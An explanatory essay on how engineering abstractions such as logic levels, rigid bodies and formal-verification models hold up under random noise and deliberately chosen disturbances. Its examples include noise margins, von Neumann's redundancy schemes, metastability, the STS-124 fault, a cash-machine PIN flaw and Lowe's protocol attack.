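# Passive and adversarial robustness of engineering abstractions

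## What engineering abstractions are and what they leave out

An engineering abstraction describes a system using a few variables that can be predicted without tracking the rest. Programmers treat a cell in a memory chip as a 0 or a 1, although the cell holds an electric charge that drifts over time. Machine designers treat a steel arm as a rigid body with a position and an angle, although the arm bends, warms up, and vibrates when hit. These abstractions omit almost all of the physics but rarely fail in ordinary use.

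Engineering abstractions fail more often when someone chooses the disturbance for its effect. Attackers have flipped bits in memory that they had no permission to write, and lock pickers open locks without the key. An abstraction has passive robustness if it holds under disturbances that do not depend on what would break it, such as heat, vibration or stray radio signals, and adversarial robustness if it holds under the worst disturbance that a stated opponent can produce.

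### A map and a rule

An abstraction consists of a map, which assigns each detailed state of the system to one of a few abstract states, and a rule for how the abstract states change. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026), in *When does a control system compute?*, use a light switch as their simplest case, mapping up to 0 and down to 1. The opposite mapping would work equally well.

Write *x* for the detailed state, *f* for what the physics does to it in one step, *a* for the map and *g* for the abstract rule. One can let the physics run and then map the result, which gives *a*(*f*(*x*)). Or one can map first and then apply the rule, which gives *g*(*a*(*x*)). The abstraction works when both routes arrive at the same abstract state:

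*a*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*a*(*x*))

Mathematicians draw this as a square with two paths between opposite corners, and say the square "commutes" when the paths agree. Horsman and colleagues require only that they agree within an error that suits the problem, over a sufficient range of starting states. *Object oriented models vs. data analysis* (2015) describes the condition in terms of observation. Lumping the detailed states together and then watching the coarse process must give the same result as watching the detailed process and then lumping. Once the square commutes, one path is enough, as *When does a physical system compute?* (2013) points out for computers. A designer takes the abstract path to predict what a machine will do, while a computer user takes the physical path, running the machine to learn the answer to an abstract problem.

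An inverter is a circuit that turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. Suppose voltages up to 0.3 volts count as 0, voltages from 0.7 volts upwards count as 1, and the input is 0.12 volts. By the physical route, the transistors respond, the output settles at perhaps 0.94 volts, and the map turns that into a 1. By the abstract route, the map turns 0.12 volts into a 0 and the rule turns the 0 into a 1. An input of 0.05 or 0.21 volts would give a slightly different output voltage but the same bit.

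The gap between 0.3 and 0.7 volts is deliberate. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017), an introductory course text, explains it by describing a system that fails. A chain of circuit blocks copies or inverts a picture whose shades are voltages, with 0 volts for black and 1 volt for white. Each block adds a small error. Because every voltage stands for a legitimate shade, later blocks cannot distinguish errors from real differences in the picture, so the errors accumulate and the picture blurs. Allowing only two values solves this, provided that nobody has to decide exactly where one value ends and the other begins, since measuring a voltage very close to a single threshold is slow and expensive. Designers therefore use two thresholds and promise no particular behaviour for voltages in the "forbidden zone" between them. Outputs must also meet tighter limits than inputs. The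 difference is the noise margin, the voltage error that a signal can carry and still be read correctly by the next gate.

The steel arm needs the tolerance that Horsman and colleagues build into their square, because the square's two routes never agree exactly for the arm. The arm is a solid bar one metre long and five centimetres square, with a joint at one end. Its detailed state includes the positions of some 2 × 10²⁶ atoms. Its abstract state is the position of the joint and the angle of the bar, from which geometry gives the position of the tip. When a load *F* hangs from the tip, the standard formula for a bar held firmly at one end gives a bend of *FL*³/(3*EI*), where *L* is the length, *E* the stiffness of the material (about 200 gigapascals for steel) and *I* a number that depends on the cross-section. For 100 newtons, roughly the weight of ten kilograms, the bend is 0.3 millimetres.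 A designer who needs the tip's position to within a millimetre can treat the bar as rigid for loads up to a little over 300 newtons, if they are applied slowly.

### The stack of levels in a computer

A level of description is one layer in a stack of such models. The detailed states of one level are the abstract states of the level beneath it. Agarwal and Lang's MIT course *Circuits and Electronics* (2007) opens with a drawing of the whole stack, from measurements of nature through physical laws, circuits, logic, clocked logic, processor instruction sets and programming languages to operating systems and browsers.

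Engineers gain simplicity at every level by accepting constraints, as the step from physical laws to circuits shows. Electric and magnetic fields obey Maxwell's equations, which Berggren (2023), in notes for MIT students, calls too complex to use effectively without advanced mathematics. Circuit theory replaces them with simple sums of voltages and currents, and treats each component as a single lump with terminals. The sums are correct if the circuit satisfies three constraints: magnetic flux outside the components must not change, electric charge inside them must not change, and signals must be far slower than light. Lecture slides on edX, an online course platform, list these constraints and describe them as ones that engineers impose on themselves.

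The variables change from each level of abstraction to the next one up. According to *Computer Engineering*, the parts at the device level are pieces of semiconductor, insulator and metal, which semiconductor physics and materials science describe. The circuit level uses continuous quantities such as voltage, current and magnetic flux, and the logic level uses only 0s and 1s.

| Level of description | Variables that it keeps | What someone working at this level takes for granted |
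|---|---|---|
| Device physics | charges and fields in a piece of silicon | the factory produced the intended shapes and materials |
| Circuit | voltage and current at each terminal | flux outside and charge inside the components stay constant; signals are slow compared with light |
| Logic | a 0 or 1 on each wire | voltages settle outside the forbidden zone; a gate's output depends on its inputs alone |
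| Clocked logic | the stored bits at each tick of the clock | every gate settles before the next tick; a stored bit stays until something overwrites it |
| Instruction set | registers and numbered memory locations | the circuits carry out each instruction as the manual describes |
| Program | named quantities such as *a*, *b* and *c* | the translation into instructions is correct; memory returns what the program last wrote |

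This arrangement saves a lot of work. According to another set of the edX slides, logic designers need not care what is inside a gate. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's text, if every gate follows the rules and no signal loops back on itself, a system of any size will follow them too. Programmers benefit most. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) give the example of a script that runs *c* = *a* + *b*. The value of *c* depends on the values of *a* and *b*, not on, for instance, the spin of the electrons in the transistors. They call a level causally closed when setting its own variables is enough to guarantee outcomes at that same level.

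### Validity conditions and omitted variables

The OpenStax textbook chapter *Computer Levels of Abstraction* defines abstraction as the removal of unimportant elements. This fairly describes what engineers do, but whether an element is unimportant depends on what happens to the system. Engineers can ignore the bending of the steel bar at 100 newtons, but ignoring it at 1,000 newtons ruins the prediction.

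The validity conditions of an abstraction are the range of states and inputs within which its predictions hold. For the bar, they include limits on the load and on how fast it is applied. For a logic gate, they include waiting for the delay the manufacturer specifies, because the output may be wrong before then. An omitted variable is a physical quantity that the abstraction does not represent, such as the exact voltage within the range that counts as 0, a chip's temperature, its power consumption, or the time a program takes to run.

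The variables an abstraction omits can make a system behave differently than the abstraction predicts, as when charge leaks out of a memory cell and a 1 becomes a 0. Omitted variables such as timing or power use can also carry information out of the system. This is called a side channel, and it can exist even when the abstraction predicts every bit correctly.

Engineers usually have to state an abstraction's validity conditions in terms of the variables it drops, so people working higher in the stack cannot check those conditions themselves. A programmer, for example, has no expression for "the charge in this memory cell is getting low", and has to trust that someone further down has checked the charge.

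### Proofs about models

Formal verification means proving, usually with a computer checking each step, that every behaviour of a model satisfies a stated property. Whereas a test covers the cases that somebody ran, a proof covers every case in the model, including those nobody thought of. *Coalgebraic Infinite Traces and Kleisli Simulations* (Urabe and Hasuo, 2015) describes a typical arrangement, in which one model represents the implementation and another the specification. The verifier shows that every sequence of outputs from the first is also a possible sequence from the second. If the specification plainly contains nothing dangerous, neither does the implementation.

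The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can access which parts of memory. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code always follows its abstract specification, to their knowledge the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel. They assumed that the compiler, some handwritten low-level code and the hardware were correct. The project has since extended the proof to the binary code for some types of processor, so the proof for those processors no longer assumes a correct compiler, but it still assumes correct hardware. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, this means that nobody has tampered with the machine and that it runs within its operating conditions. The proof that secrets do not leak also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information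 could travel. The developers say this assumption is false and that the proof does not cover timing channels. They add that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and have to be checked by other means.

A proof about a model carries over to the real system only if the model includes everything that the system can do. An abstraction with this property is a sound abstraction: its allowed behaviours include every behaviour of the real system. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proposal to prove AI systems safe relative to a mathematical model of the world, give a formal definition in a footnote. The real system has a set of states *X* and a step *f* that takes each state to a probability distribution over next states. The abstraction has its own set of states *A*, its own step *g*, and a relation *a* that links each detailed state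 to a set of abstract ones. The abstraction is sound if

*f* ∘ *a* ⪯ *a* ∘ *g*

Operations are written from left to right in the order they are performed. Taking a concrete step and then mapping to the abstract state must give no more than mapping first and then taking an abstract step. Soundness lets the abstract route contain extra possibilities, whereas the commuting square required the two routes to agree. If each step has a set of possible results instead of probabilities, ⪯ means "is a subset of", the ordering Urabe and Hasuo use for such systems.

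A toy memory cell illustrates the definition. It has four levels of charge: empty, low, high and full. The map sends empty and low to 0, and high and full to 1. At each step, a circuit drains a low cell to empty and charges a high cell to full, and leaves empty and full cells unchanged. The abstract rule is that a bit keeps its value. From all four levels, running the circuit for one step and then applying the map gives the same bit as applying the map and then the abstract rule.

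If the designer missed some physics, a cell at the high level may leak and drop to low before the circuit reaches it.

| Detailed state | Possible next states | Step, then map | Map, then rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | empty | 0 | 0 |
| low | empty | 0 | 0 |
| high | full or low | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| full | full | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, the physical route has a result that the abstract route lacks, so the rule is unsound. One could validly prove from it that stored bits last forever, which is false of the real cell. Loosening the rule so that a 1 may become either a 0 or a 1 fixes this, because every entry in the third column then lies within the fourth. A verifier can still prove that a 0 never turns into a 1, which is true of the real cell. It can no longer prove that a 1 lasts, even for a cell that starts full and would keep its bit for good. This is called over-approximation. The model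 deliberately allows more than can happen, so whatever is proved from it also holds for the real cell.

Under this definition, if a voltage in the forbidden zone maps to no abstract state, a step that ends there adds nothing to the left-hand side, and the condition holds vacuously. For systems that run forever, Urabe and Hasuo rule this out by requiring every detailed state to map to at least one abstract state, and to only finitely many. A voltage in the zone should map to both 0 and 1.

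Testing could easily miss the fault in the toy cell. An engineer who always writes a 1 by filling the cell would never see the tight rule fail, because a full cell does not reach the high level by itself. Someone trying to cause a flip would drain the cell a little first.

Engineering abstractions tend to hold up well under natural conditions and badly against a determined opponent. In an online discussion in August 2024, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, wrote that today's chips isolate their layers fairly well, but gave Rowhammer as a counterexample. In that attack, someone flips bits in one row of memory by repeatedly activating nearby rows. His mechanical example was a steel beam whose manufacture somebody has tampered with, so that the elastic properties an engineer correctly looked up may not describe it. Rosas and colleagues remark that it is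 almost impossible to change the momentum of one chosen molecule in a glass of water, but easy to warm the whole glass. Most of what happens to a machine is similarly untargeted. Memory chips run for years in hot server rooms, near power supplies and exposed to cosmic rays, and their cells still behave as bits nearly all the time. On many chips, however, a short program written for the purpose has been enough to disrupt that behavior.

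## Why random disturbance rarely breaks an abstraction

Heat jostles the electrons in every wire of a computer, and the power supply and neighbouring wires add further disturbances. These disturbances don't depend on which voltage a particular gate would misread. The commuting square allows an exact definition of passive robustness against them.

Let *w* be the disturbance during one step, so that the physics takes the detailed state *x* to *f*(*x*, *w*), and let *w* follow some probability distribution *D*. The abstraction is passively robust over *T* steps, with failure chance δ, if for every starting state within its validity conditions

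P( *a*(*f*(*x*, *w*)) ≠ *g*(*a*(*x*)) at some step up to *T* ) ≤ δ

For the steel bar, "≠" means "differs by more than the tolerance". For a logic signal, a voltage that ends up in the forbidden zone also counts as a failure.

Passive robustness is always relative to a particular distribution of disturbances *D*. A memory chip that is passively robust in a server room may not be in orbit, where radiation is stronger. *D* must also not depend on which disturbances cause failures, so a small failure probability δ does not guarantee robustness against someone who can choose the disturbance *w* directly.

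Four things keep δ small. The signal can be much larger than the noise. Circuits can restore the signal before errors accumulate. The abstract variable can be an average over many independent parts, whose errors largely cancel. Disturbing the omitted variables may take far more energy than the surroundings supply, or those variables may settle far faster than the abstract variables change. Logic gates depend mostly on a large signal and on restoration, and steel bars depend mostly on averaging and on this separation in energy or time.

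### Margins and restoration in an inverter

Chips of the TTL family, an older type of logic that runs on 5 volts, have four published thresholds. A gate must output at most 0.5 volts for a 0 and at least 2.7 volts for a 1. It must accept any input up to 0.8 volts as a 0 and any input of 2.0 volts or more as a 1. All About Circuits, an online electronics textbook, subtracts these to get noise margins of 0.3 volts for a 0 (0.8 − 0.5) and 0.7 volts for a 1 (2.7 − 2.0).

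Suppose a gate sends a 0 at the highest permitted voltage, 0.5 volts, and interference adds 0.25 volts on the way. The next gate, an inverter, receives 0.75 volts. This is still a valid 0, so the inverter must output at least 2.7 volts, a valid 1. The next wire therefore starts with a full margin, just as it would have without the interference.

Restoration requires gain, the ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that causes it. While the input of a TTL inverter rises from 0.8 to 2.0 volts, its output has to fall from at least 2.7 volts to at most 0.5. That is a fall of at least 2.2 volts over a rise of 1.2, so the average gain is at least about 1.8, ignoring the sign. This steep stretch in the middle allows the curve to be nearly flat at both ends, which shrinks errors. Where the gain is 0.1, an input error of 0.2 volts becomes an output error of 0.02. Lecture slides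 from UC Santa Cruz (2018) define the normal operating region of an inverter as the region where the gain is below one.

Both parts of the curve are necessary. An MIT slide titled *Restoring Logic* lists the requirements as "1. Gain 2. Nonlinearity". If the gain were 0.9 everywhere, errors would shrink, but the difference between a 0 and a 1 would also shrink, from 2.2 volts to under 0.8 after ten gates. If it were 1.8 everywhere, every error would grow along with the signal.

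A gain below one keeps noise from building up over a long chain of gates. Suppose each gate adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 30 millivolts. With a gain of exactly one, the errors add up like the steps of a random walk, and after 100 gates their standard deviation is 300 millivolts, as large as the margin. About one in six 0s would have too high a voltage. With a gain of 0.1 near the valid levels, the standard deviation stays at about 30 millivolts however long the chain is.

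Information held anywhere during a computation also decays and "must be actively maintained", as Gács (1986) noted in work on reliable computation with unreliable components. Ordinary computer memory maintains its bits by reading and rewriting each cell many times a second.

### How often noise exceeds the margin

If noise follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ and average zero, the chance that it exceeds a margin *m* at a given moment is

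P = ½ erfc( *m* / (σ√2) ) ≈ σ / (*m*√(2π)) · exp( −*m*² / 2σ² )

where erfc is the standard function for the area under the tails of the curve. The ratio *m*/σ appears squared inside an exponential, so small changes in it have enormous effects. A chip with a billion gates, each switching a billion times a second, goes through about 3 × 10²⁵ switching events a year. For a margin of 0.3 volts, the formula gives:

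| Noise σ | Margin divided by σ | Chance of error per event | Expected errors per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mV | 12 | 2 × 10⁻³³ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 30 mV | 10 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 240 |
| 36 mV | 8.3 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1 billion |

If noise causes a few errors a week, lowering it by a sixth cuts the rate to less than one error in ten million years, and raising it by a fifth increases the rate to dozens of errors every second.

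Designers work with ratios of this size. *Noise-based logic* (2008) cites a rule that a margin of 12 times the noise keeps the chance of error in microprocessors around 10⁻²⁵. That is eight orders of magnitude above the figure in the table. The estimate comes from a formula for how often a fluctuating voltage crosses a threshold, and estimates this far out in a tail depend heavily on the method.

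Heat alone produces less noise than the table assumes. The standard formula for thermal noise on a capacitor is √(*kT*/*C*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the temperature and *C* the capacitance. It gives about 9 millivolts at room temperature for 50 attofarads, a capacitance that modern transistors can reach. *Dissipation-Reliability Tradeoff for Stochastic CMOS Bits in Series* (Murphy, Nicholson and colleagues, 2026) models bits made from CMOS, the standard transistor technology, electron by electron. In the model, the typical time before heat flips a bit grows exponentially with the square of the supply voltage. The calculations cover only supplies of 1.1 to 1.4 times the thermal voltage of 26 millivolts, because at higher voltages flips become too rare to resolve. Ordinary logic runs at 0.7 to 1 volt, so its stability against heat is an extrapolation from these results, although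 with a large margin.

The table's numbers depend on several assumptions about the noise. The weakest is that the noise stays Gaussian out to ten standard deviations, which nobody can check by measuring typical noise. *Large deviations theory for noisy non-linear electronics* (2022) notes that thermal noise in transistors operating at low voltage comes from the passage of individual electrons, and that the Gaussian approximation fails for its rare, large fluctuations. *Noise in Physical Systems*, a chapter of an MIT course text, cautions that many physical systems have tails that fall off much more slowly than a Gaussian's. If just one event in a trillion has noise ten times larger than usual, with σ at 300 millivolts instead of 30, the 240 errors a year become about five trillion.

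The calculation also assumes that σ is constant and that the noise averages zero at every gate. A dip in the supply voltage can violate the second assumption at every gate at once. If the dip takes 50 millivolts off each margin, the ratio falls from 10 to 8.3, and the chip makes dozens of errors a second until the supply recovers.

Calculating the expected number of errors does not require the errors to be independent, because averages add either way. Independence does affect when errors occur. If 240 errors are spread over a year, they arrive one at a time, and a code that repairs single flipped bits can correct them. It could not correct the same number within a millisecond. The model used by Murphy and colleagues assumes that the timing of one electron's hop gives no information about when the next will come. It leaves out several kinds of persistent noise found in real devices, including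 slow "flicker" noise and the jumps caused when a single defect in the material traps and releases an electron.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

A noise margin protects a gate that works as designed. In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann considered gates that sometimes malfunction. He assumed that each component had the same probability ε of producing the wrong output at every operation, independently of everything else in the machine.

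Without correction, random errors accumulate in stored data. If a memory component feeds its output back to its input and flips the stored bit with probability ε in each cycle, then after *s* cycles it retains a fraction (1 − 2ε)^*s* of its original advantage over a coin toss. For ε = 0.5%, that fraction is about 0.00004 after 1,000 cycles.

Von Neumann's first remedy was to run three copies of a circuit and take a majority vote. Suppose each of the three inputs to a voting component is wrong with probability η, and the errors are independent. The voter's output is then wrong with probability

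η\* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Voting reduces errors because two copies must fail in the same operation to mislead the voter, which is where the η² comes from. If each copy's error rate η is 2% and the voter's own error rate ε is 0.5%, the error rate after voting, η\*, is about 0.6%. Further rounds bring it close to 0.5% but no lower. If ε is one sixth or more, voting introduces more errors than it removes, and repeated rounds push the error rate toward 50%. Von Neumann's full proof also has to handle voting components whose three inputs are supposed to differ, and for those his construction needs ε below 0.73%.

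This construction needs far too many components. Their number triples with each additional step in the longest chain of operations, so a calculation 160 steps deep would take about 2 × 10⁷⁶. He therefore proposed a second method, multiplexing, which replaces each wire with a bundle of *N* wires. The bundle stands for a 1 if at least 93% of its wires are on and for a 0 if at most 7% are on, and anything in between is a malfunction.

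A bundle behaves much like a voltage. Its forbidden zone runs from 7% to 93%, and the circuits that process bundles have to alternate with circuits that restore them. If a restoring circuit takes majority votes among randomly chosen groups of three wires, repeated restoration reduces the share of wrong wires from 20% to about 10%, then 3%, then 0.3%. Each restoration turns a fraction α of wrong wires into 3α² − 2α³, a curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, like the inverter's.

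Averaging makes large bundles extremely reliable. The number of wires that a bundle can afford to lose grows in proportion to *N*, while the random variation in the number that fail grows only as √*N*. Multiplexing works for ε below about 1.07%. With ε at 0.5%, the chance that a bundle operation malfunctions, as an editor recalculated it for a 2010 edition of the lectures, is:

| Wires per bundle | Chance of malfunction |
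|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻² |
| 5,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

In von Neumann's example, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. A quarter more wires would make it some 1,600 times more reliable. He considered bundles of this size impractical with the technology of the time.

All of these results assume that errors are independent. If the errors on the three inputs may be related, the general bound on the voter's error is ε + 3η instead of η\*. This bound is always larger than η, so it grows with every stage. In the example above it is 6.5%, more than ten times the figure for independent errors. Von Neumann had to protect independence in his own design, because when a voter's output splits into three wires, all three are right or wrong together. He scrambled the wires between stages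 so that the next voters received unrelated ones. He warned that without the scrambling, errors may be amplified instead of cancelled, and a machine with feedback may perpetuate its mistakes. He also called the assumption of a constant, independent error rate "unrealistic". A real component's chance of failure may depend on its inputs and its history, and it probably differs from one component to another.

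Murphy and colleagues coupled several CMOS units in a chain so that the whole chain stores one bit. The time between errors grows with the length of the chain, but more slowly than the exponential growth expected if every unit had to fail at once to flip the bit. They attribute the difference to flips that begin in one place and spread along the chain. For the same stability, raising the supply voltage wastes less energy than adding units.

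### Why a steel bar can count as rigid

The steel bar has no circuits to restore it. Its rigidity depends on how little the usual disturbances can do to it.

A force of 100 newtons at the tip produces a maximum stress of about 4.8 megapascals in the steel, near the joint. Common structural steel yields, meaning that it bends permanently, at about 250 megapascals, which this bar reaches at a load of about 5,200 newtons. A 100-newton load is 2% of that, so the bar springs back once the load is gone. The tip moves beyond its one-millimetre tolerance at a little over 300 newtons, when the bar is still far from damage.

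Thermal motion is negligible by comparison. The bar's atoms vibrate, but their movements are largely unrelated and average out. The bar's stiffness at the tip is 3*EI*/*L*³, about 310,000 newtons per metre, and the thermal energy *kT* at room temperature is 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the tip moves randomly by about 10⁻¹³ metres, roughly a thousandth of an atom's width. Bending the bar to its yield point takes about 43 joules, some 10²² times *kT*. By contrast, a bit on a 50-attofarad capacitor at 1 volt has a stored energy of only about 6,000 *kT*.

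Time matters as well. The lowest natural frequency of the bar, at which it swings if someone pulls the tip aside and lets go, is about 41 hertz. A load that oscillates at frequency *f* bends the bar more than a steady load of the same size by a factor of about

1 / (1 − (*f*/41)²)

as long as *f* is well below 41. At 4 hertz the extra bending is 1%, and a designer can use the steady-load formula as it stands. At 20 hertz it is about 30%, and at 30 hertz the bending more than doubles. Near 41 hertz, only the damping of the bar limits its motion.

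A sharp knock is too brief to treat as a slow load. Suppose a half-kilogram hammer hits the tip at two metres per second and stops on impact. The tip then swings about 0.8 millimetres each way, nearly the whole tolerance, until friction in the joint and the metal stops it. The rigid description fails briefly and then becomes accurate again, which is usually good enough for a machine that waits before its next measurement.

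### Faults that nobody expected

These calculations take the distribution of disturbances as known. *Murphy Was an Optimist*, a set of slides by Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, collects failures for which the designers had the distribution wrong. Safety-critical systems usually have to fail less than once in 10⁷ to 10⁹ hours. According to Driscoll, a designer halfway through a 40-year career has less than 5,000 hours of hands-on experience with the systems, almost none of it in the environment where they operate. When a designer says that a fault cannot happen, it means that the designer has not seen the fault in those hours.

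His main example is the space shuttle mission STS-124. On 13 May 2008, while crews were loading fuel, the shuttle's four main computers disagreed, three against one. Three seconds later the split was two, one and one, and during troubleshooting the last two also disagreed. The cause was a cracked diode in a unit that sent messages to all four computers. The computers and the connections between them were not faulty.

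The crack made the diode behave as a capacitor, so the voltage for the first bits of each message rose slowly. Some of those bits fell between the valid ranges, a condition that Driscoll calls a logic value of "1/2". The voltage at which a receiver switches from 0 to 1 varies with manufacture, temperature and supply voltage, and signal losses differ along the line. Some computers therefore read a bit as 1 while others read the same bit as 0. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, meaning one that presents different symptoms to different observers. Simple voting relies on copies failing separately, but here one part corrupted the input of all four. More than 25 years earlier, in a laboratory, a resistor of the wrong value at the end of a data line had caused reflections that similarly split the computers two against two.

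Physical separation can fail in the same way. One military system had three redundant trays of electronics inside a single strong enclosure. A capacitor exploded in one tray and sent pieces of its casing through the other two, disabling all three. Multiplying the trays' small individual failure probabilities would have underestimated the chance of losing all three by many orders of magnitude.

In another case, the restoring mechanism was accidentally turned off. A memory controller could refresh its cells at several rates, including zero. When the processor was reset at certain temperatures, a slowly rising signal could cause the controller to set the rate to zero. Most of the software survived because it ran at least 40 times a second, and reading a memory cell also refreshes it. One subroutine ran less often, so the cells holding its instructions lost their contents.

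The slides show that such faults occur, but not how common they are, because one expert chose the examples for their strangeness. These faults still matter when the requirement is one failure in 10⁹ hours, because a single unconsidered cause at one in 10⁶ hours adds more to the failure rate than all the causes the designers included in their calculations.

### Metastability

Noise margins apply to voltages that have settled. Every signal that changes from 0 to 1 passes through the forbidden zone, and the abstraction is safe only if no circuit relies on the signal at that moment. Designers can arrange this within one clocked circuit, but they cannot guarantee it for signals from outside, such as a key press or a message from a chip with a different clock, because these can change at any time.

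A flip-flop is a circuit that stores its input at each tick of the clock. If the input changes too close to the tick, the flip-flop can stop with its internal voltages near the midpoint, a condition known as metastability. Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, compares it to a ball balanced on top of a hill, which the slightest disturbance will send down one side or the other. The flip-flop's own gain moves it away from the middle. The difference *V* between its two internal voltages grows as

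*V* = *V*₀ exp( *t*/τ )

where *V*₀ is the starting difference and τ is a time constant that depends on the circuit. A small *V*₀ means a long wait, and the chance that the flip-flop is still undecided after a time *t* is exp(−*t*/τ).

Metastability is common. Ginosar considers a clock at 1 gigahertz, an input that changes 100 million times a second, and a vulnerable window of 20 picoseconds around each tick. The flip-flop becomes metastable two million times a second. The usual defence, a synchronizer, adds a second flip-flop that reads the first one a clock cycle later. The average time between failures is

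exp( *S*/τ ) / (*T*_W · *F*_C · *F*_D)

where *S* is the waiting time, *T*_W the window, *F*_C the clock frequency and *F*_D the rate at which the input changes. With *S* at one nanosecond and τ at 10 picoseconds, the exponent is 100 and the result is about 4 × 10²⁹ years.

The protection depends entirely on *S* being much larger than τ, and τ is not fixed. Low supply voltage and extreme temperatures can increase it greatly, and low voltage combined with cold slows all of a chip's synchronizers at once. In Ginosar's second example, τ is 100 picoseconds, the window is 200 picoseconds, and the input changes only a thousand times a second. The exponent is now 10, and the formula gives less than two minutes between failures. With three flip-flops in a row it gives about a month, and with four, more than a thousand years. Beer and Ginosar report in *Supply Voltage and Temperature Variations in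 Synchronization Circuits* that measured reliability has worsened in chips with features of 65 nanometres and below, and that the decline becomes critical at extreme voltages and temperatures.

Ginosar opens his tutorial with a spacecraft whose power supply burned out on the ground after a year of system tests without a fault. The designers had sent the same external signal through two parallel synchronizers, a practice he lists as forbidden. One synchronizer settled on 1 and the other on 0, which put the control logic in an inconsistent state. The logic then turned on too many units at once and overloaded the supply.

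## Why chosen disturbances are worse than random ones

The diode that made the space shuttle's computers disagree cracked by accident, and the signal that burned out the spacecraft's power supply came at the wrong moment by chance. Accidents like these need several unlikely conditions to coincide, and an opponent can deliberately create those conditions at the same time.

### Murphy's computer and Satan's

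Engineers usually assume that the computer works more or less properly and that the program probably contains mistakes. In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), Anderson and Needham call this programming Murphy's computer, after the saying that anything that can go wrong will. Satan's computer is a network controlled by an opponent, and it gives "answers which are subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Their subject is cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that machines use to establish each other's identity. Designers still get these protocols wrong, even though a typical one has only two to five messages.

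One of Britain's largest banks wanted its cash machines to keep working at night, while its central computer was busy with other jobs. It stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip and gave the machines the key, so they could check PINs without contacting the bank. A criminal with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money. He taught the trick to other criminals, and the bank eventually had to move to fully online processing.

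The bank's abstraction was that a correct PIN identifies the owner of the account. Ordinary disturbances did not threaten it. A worn strip only makes a card unreadable, and a thief who finds a card has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing its four-digit PIN on each try. But nothing on the strip tied the PIN to the account number. Interbank standards called for encrypting the two together, but the bank's system was older than the standards. The criminal never had to break the encryption. According to Anderson and Needham, this is typical, since most real security failures in banking and prepaid electricity meters came from blunders in design and management.

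Needham had himself co-designed a flawed protocol, published in 1978, in which two parties, Alice and Bob, prove who they are by decrypting and returning each other's secret random numbers. Seventeen years later, Lowe found an attack that works when Alice opens a session with a dishonest third party, Charlie. Charlie decrypts her first message, re-encrypts it for Bob and sends it on as if it came from her. Only Alice can decrypt Bob's reply, so Charlie forwards it to her. She decrypts it and sends Charlie the number inside, which he returns to Bob. Bob now believes that he is talking to Alice. Ordinary use would not have exposed the flaw, because a faulty network loses, repeats and garbles messages but does not decrypt one and re-encrypt it for somebody else. The repair is to put the parties' names inside the messages.

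### The worst case and the threat model

Passive robustness allows a small chance δ of failure when the disturbance *w* follows a distribution *D*. Adversarial robustness replaces the distribution with a set. Let *W* be the set of disturbances that a stated opponent can produce in one step. The abstraction is adversarially robust over *T* steps if, for every starting state within its validity conditions and every choice of disturbances from *W*,

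*a*(*f*(*x*, *w*)) = *g*(*a*(*x*)) at every step up to *T*

with the same allowances as before for tolerances and forbidden zones. One harmful disturbance in *W* is enough to violate this, however improbable it would be as noise.

A noise margin protects against chosen disturbances as well as random ones, up to a fixed size. A TTL gate tolerates 0.3 volts of error on a 0, so it reads the 0 correctly even if an opponent adds up to 0.3 volts to the wire at any moment. An opponent who can add 0.4 volts can push the weakest permitted 0 into the forbidden zone at will, even though ordinary noise almost never does.

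If the noise nearly always stays within *W*, adversarial robustness implies passive robustness, with δ equal to the chance that the noise falls outside *W*. Passive robustness does not imply adversarial robustness. Testing a device against natural disturbances for a year, as the builders of Ginosar's spacecraft did, measures how rare the harmful disturbances are, but not how hard they are to produce on purpose.

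The set *W* comes from a threat model, a statement of what an opponent can reach, know and do. The cash machines' implicit threat model covered a thief with a stolen card but not a customer with an encoding machine. *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* (Rosenthal, Maniatis and colleagues, 2004) argues that designing defences has to start from a realistic threat model, and reports that designers disagree about what a suitable adversary can do. A model that grants the opponent too little certifies systems that will fail, but no system can be certified against an opponent who can do anything, including physically destroy the chip.

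Knowledge needs a more general definition, because a system may make random choices that the opponent cannot see. Let a strategy *s* be a rule that turns whatever the opponent observes into a disturbance, and let *S* be the set of strategies that the threat model allows. The requirement is then that for every *s* in *S*

P( the two routes disagree at some step up to *T* ) ≤ δ

where the probability covers the system's own random choices. Passive robustness is the case in which *S* contains a single strategy, "observe nothing and draw *w* from *D*". If the opponent can see everything and the physics is deterministic, each probability is 0 or 1, and the definition reduces to the worst case over *W*.

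### How much a good aim is worth

Suppose a disturbance consists of *d* numbers, such as small errors in the voltages of *d* wires, and its size *e* is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose also that only one direction in this *d*-dimensional space is harmful, and that the abstraction fails once the disturbance's component along that direction reaches *h*.

An opponent who knows the direction puts the whole disturbance there and needs a size of exactly *h*. A random disturbance has no preferred direction, so its squared size *e*² divides evenly among the *d* dimensions on average. Its mean squared component along any one direction is *e*²/*d*, and the typical component is

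*e* / √*d*

In a million dimensions, a random disturbance has to be about 1,000 times larger than a chosen one to do the same harm. Where energy is proportional to the square of size, as it is for voltages, the random disturbance needs a million times the energy.

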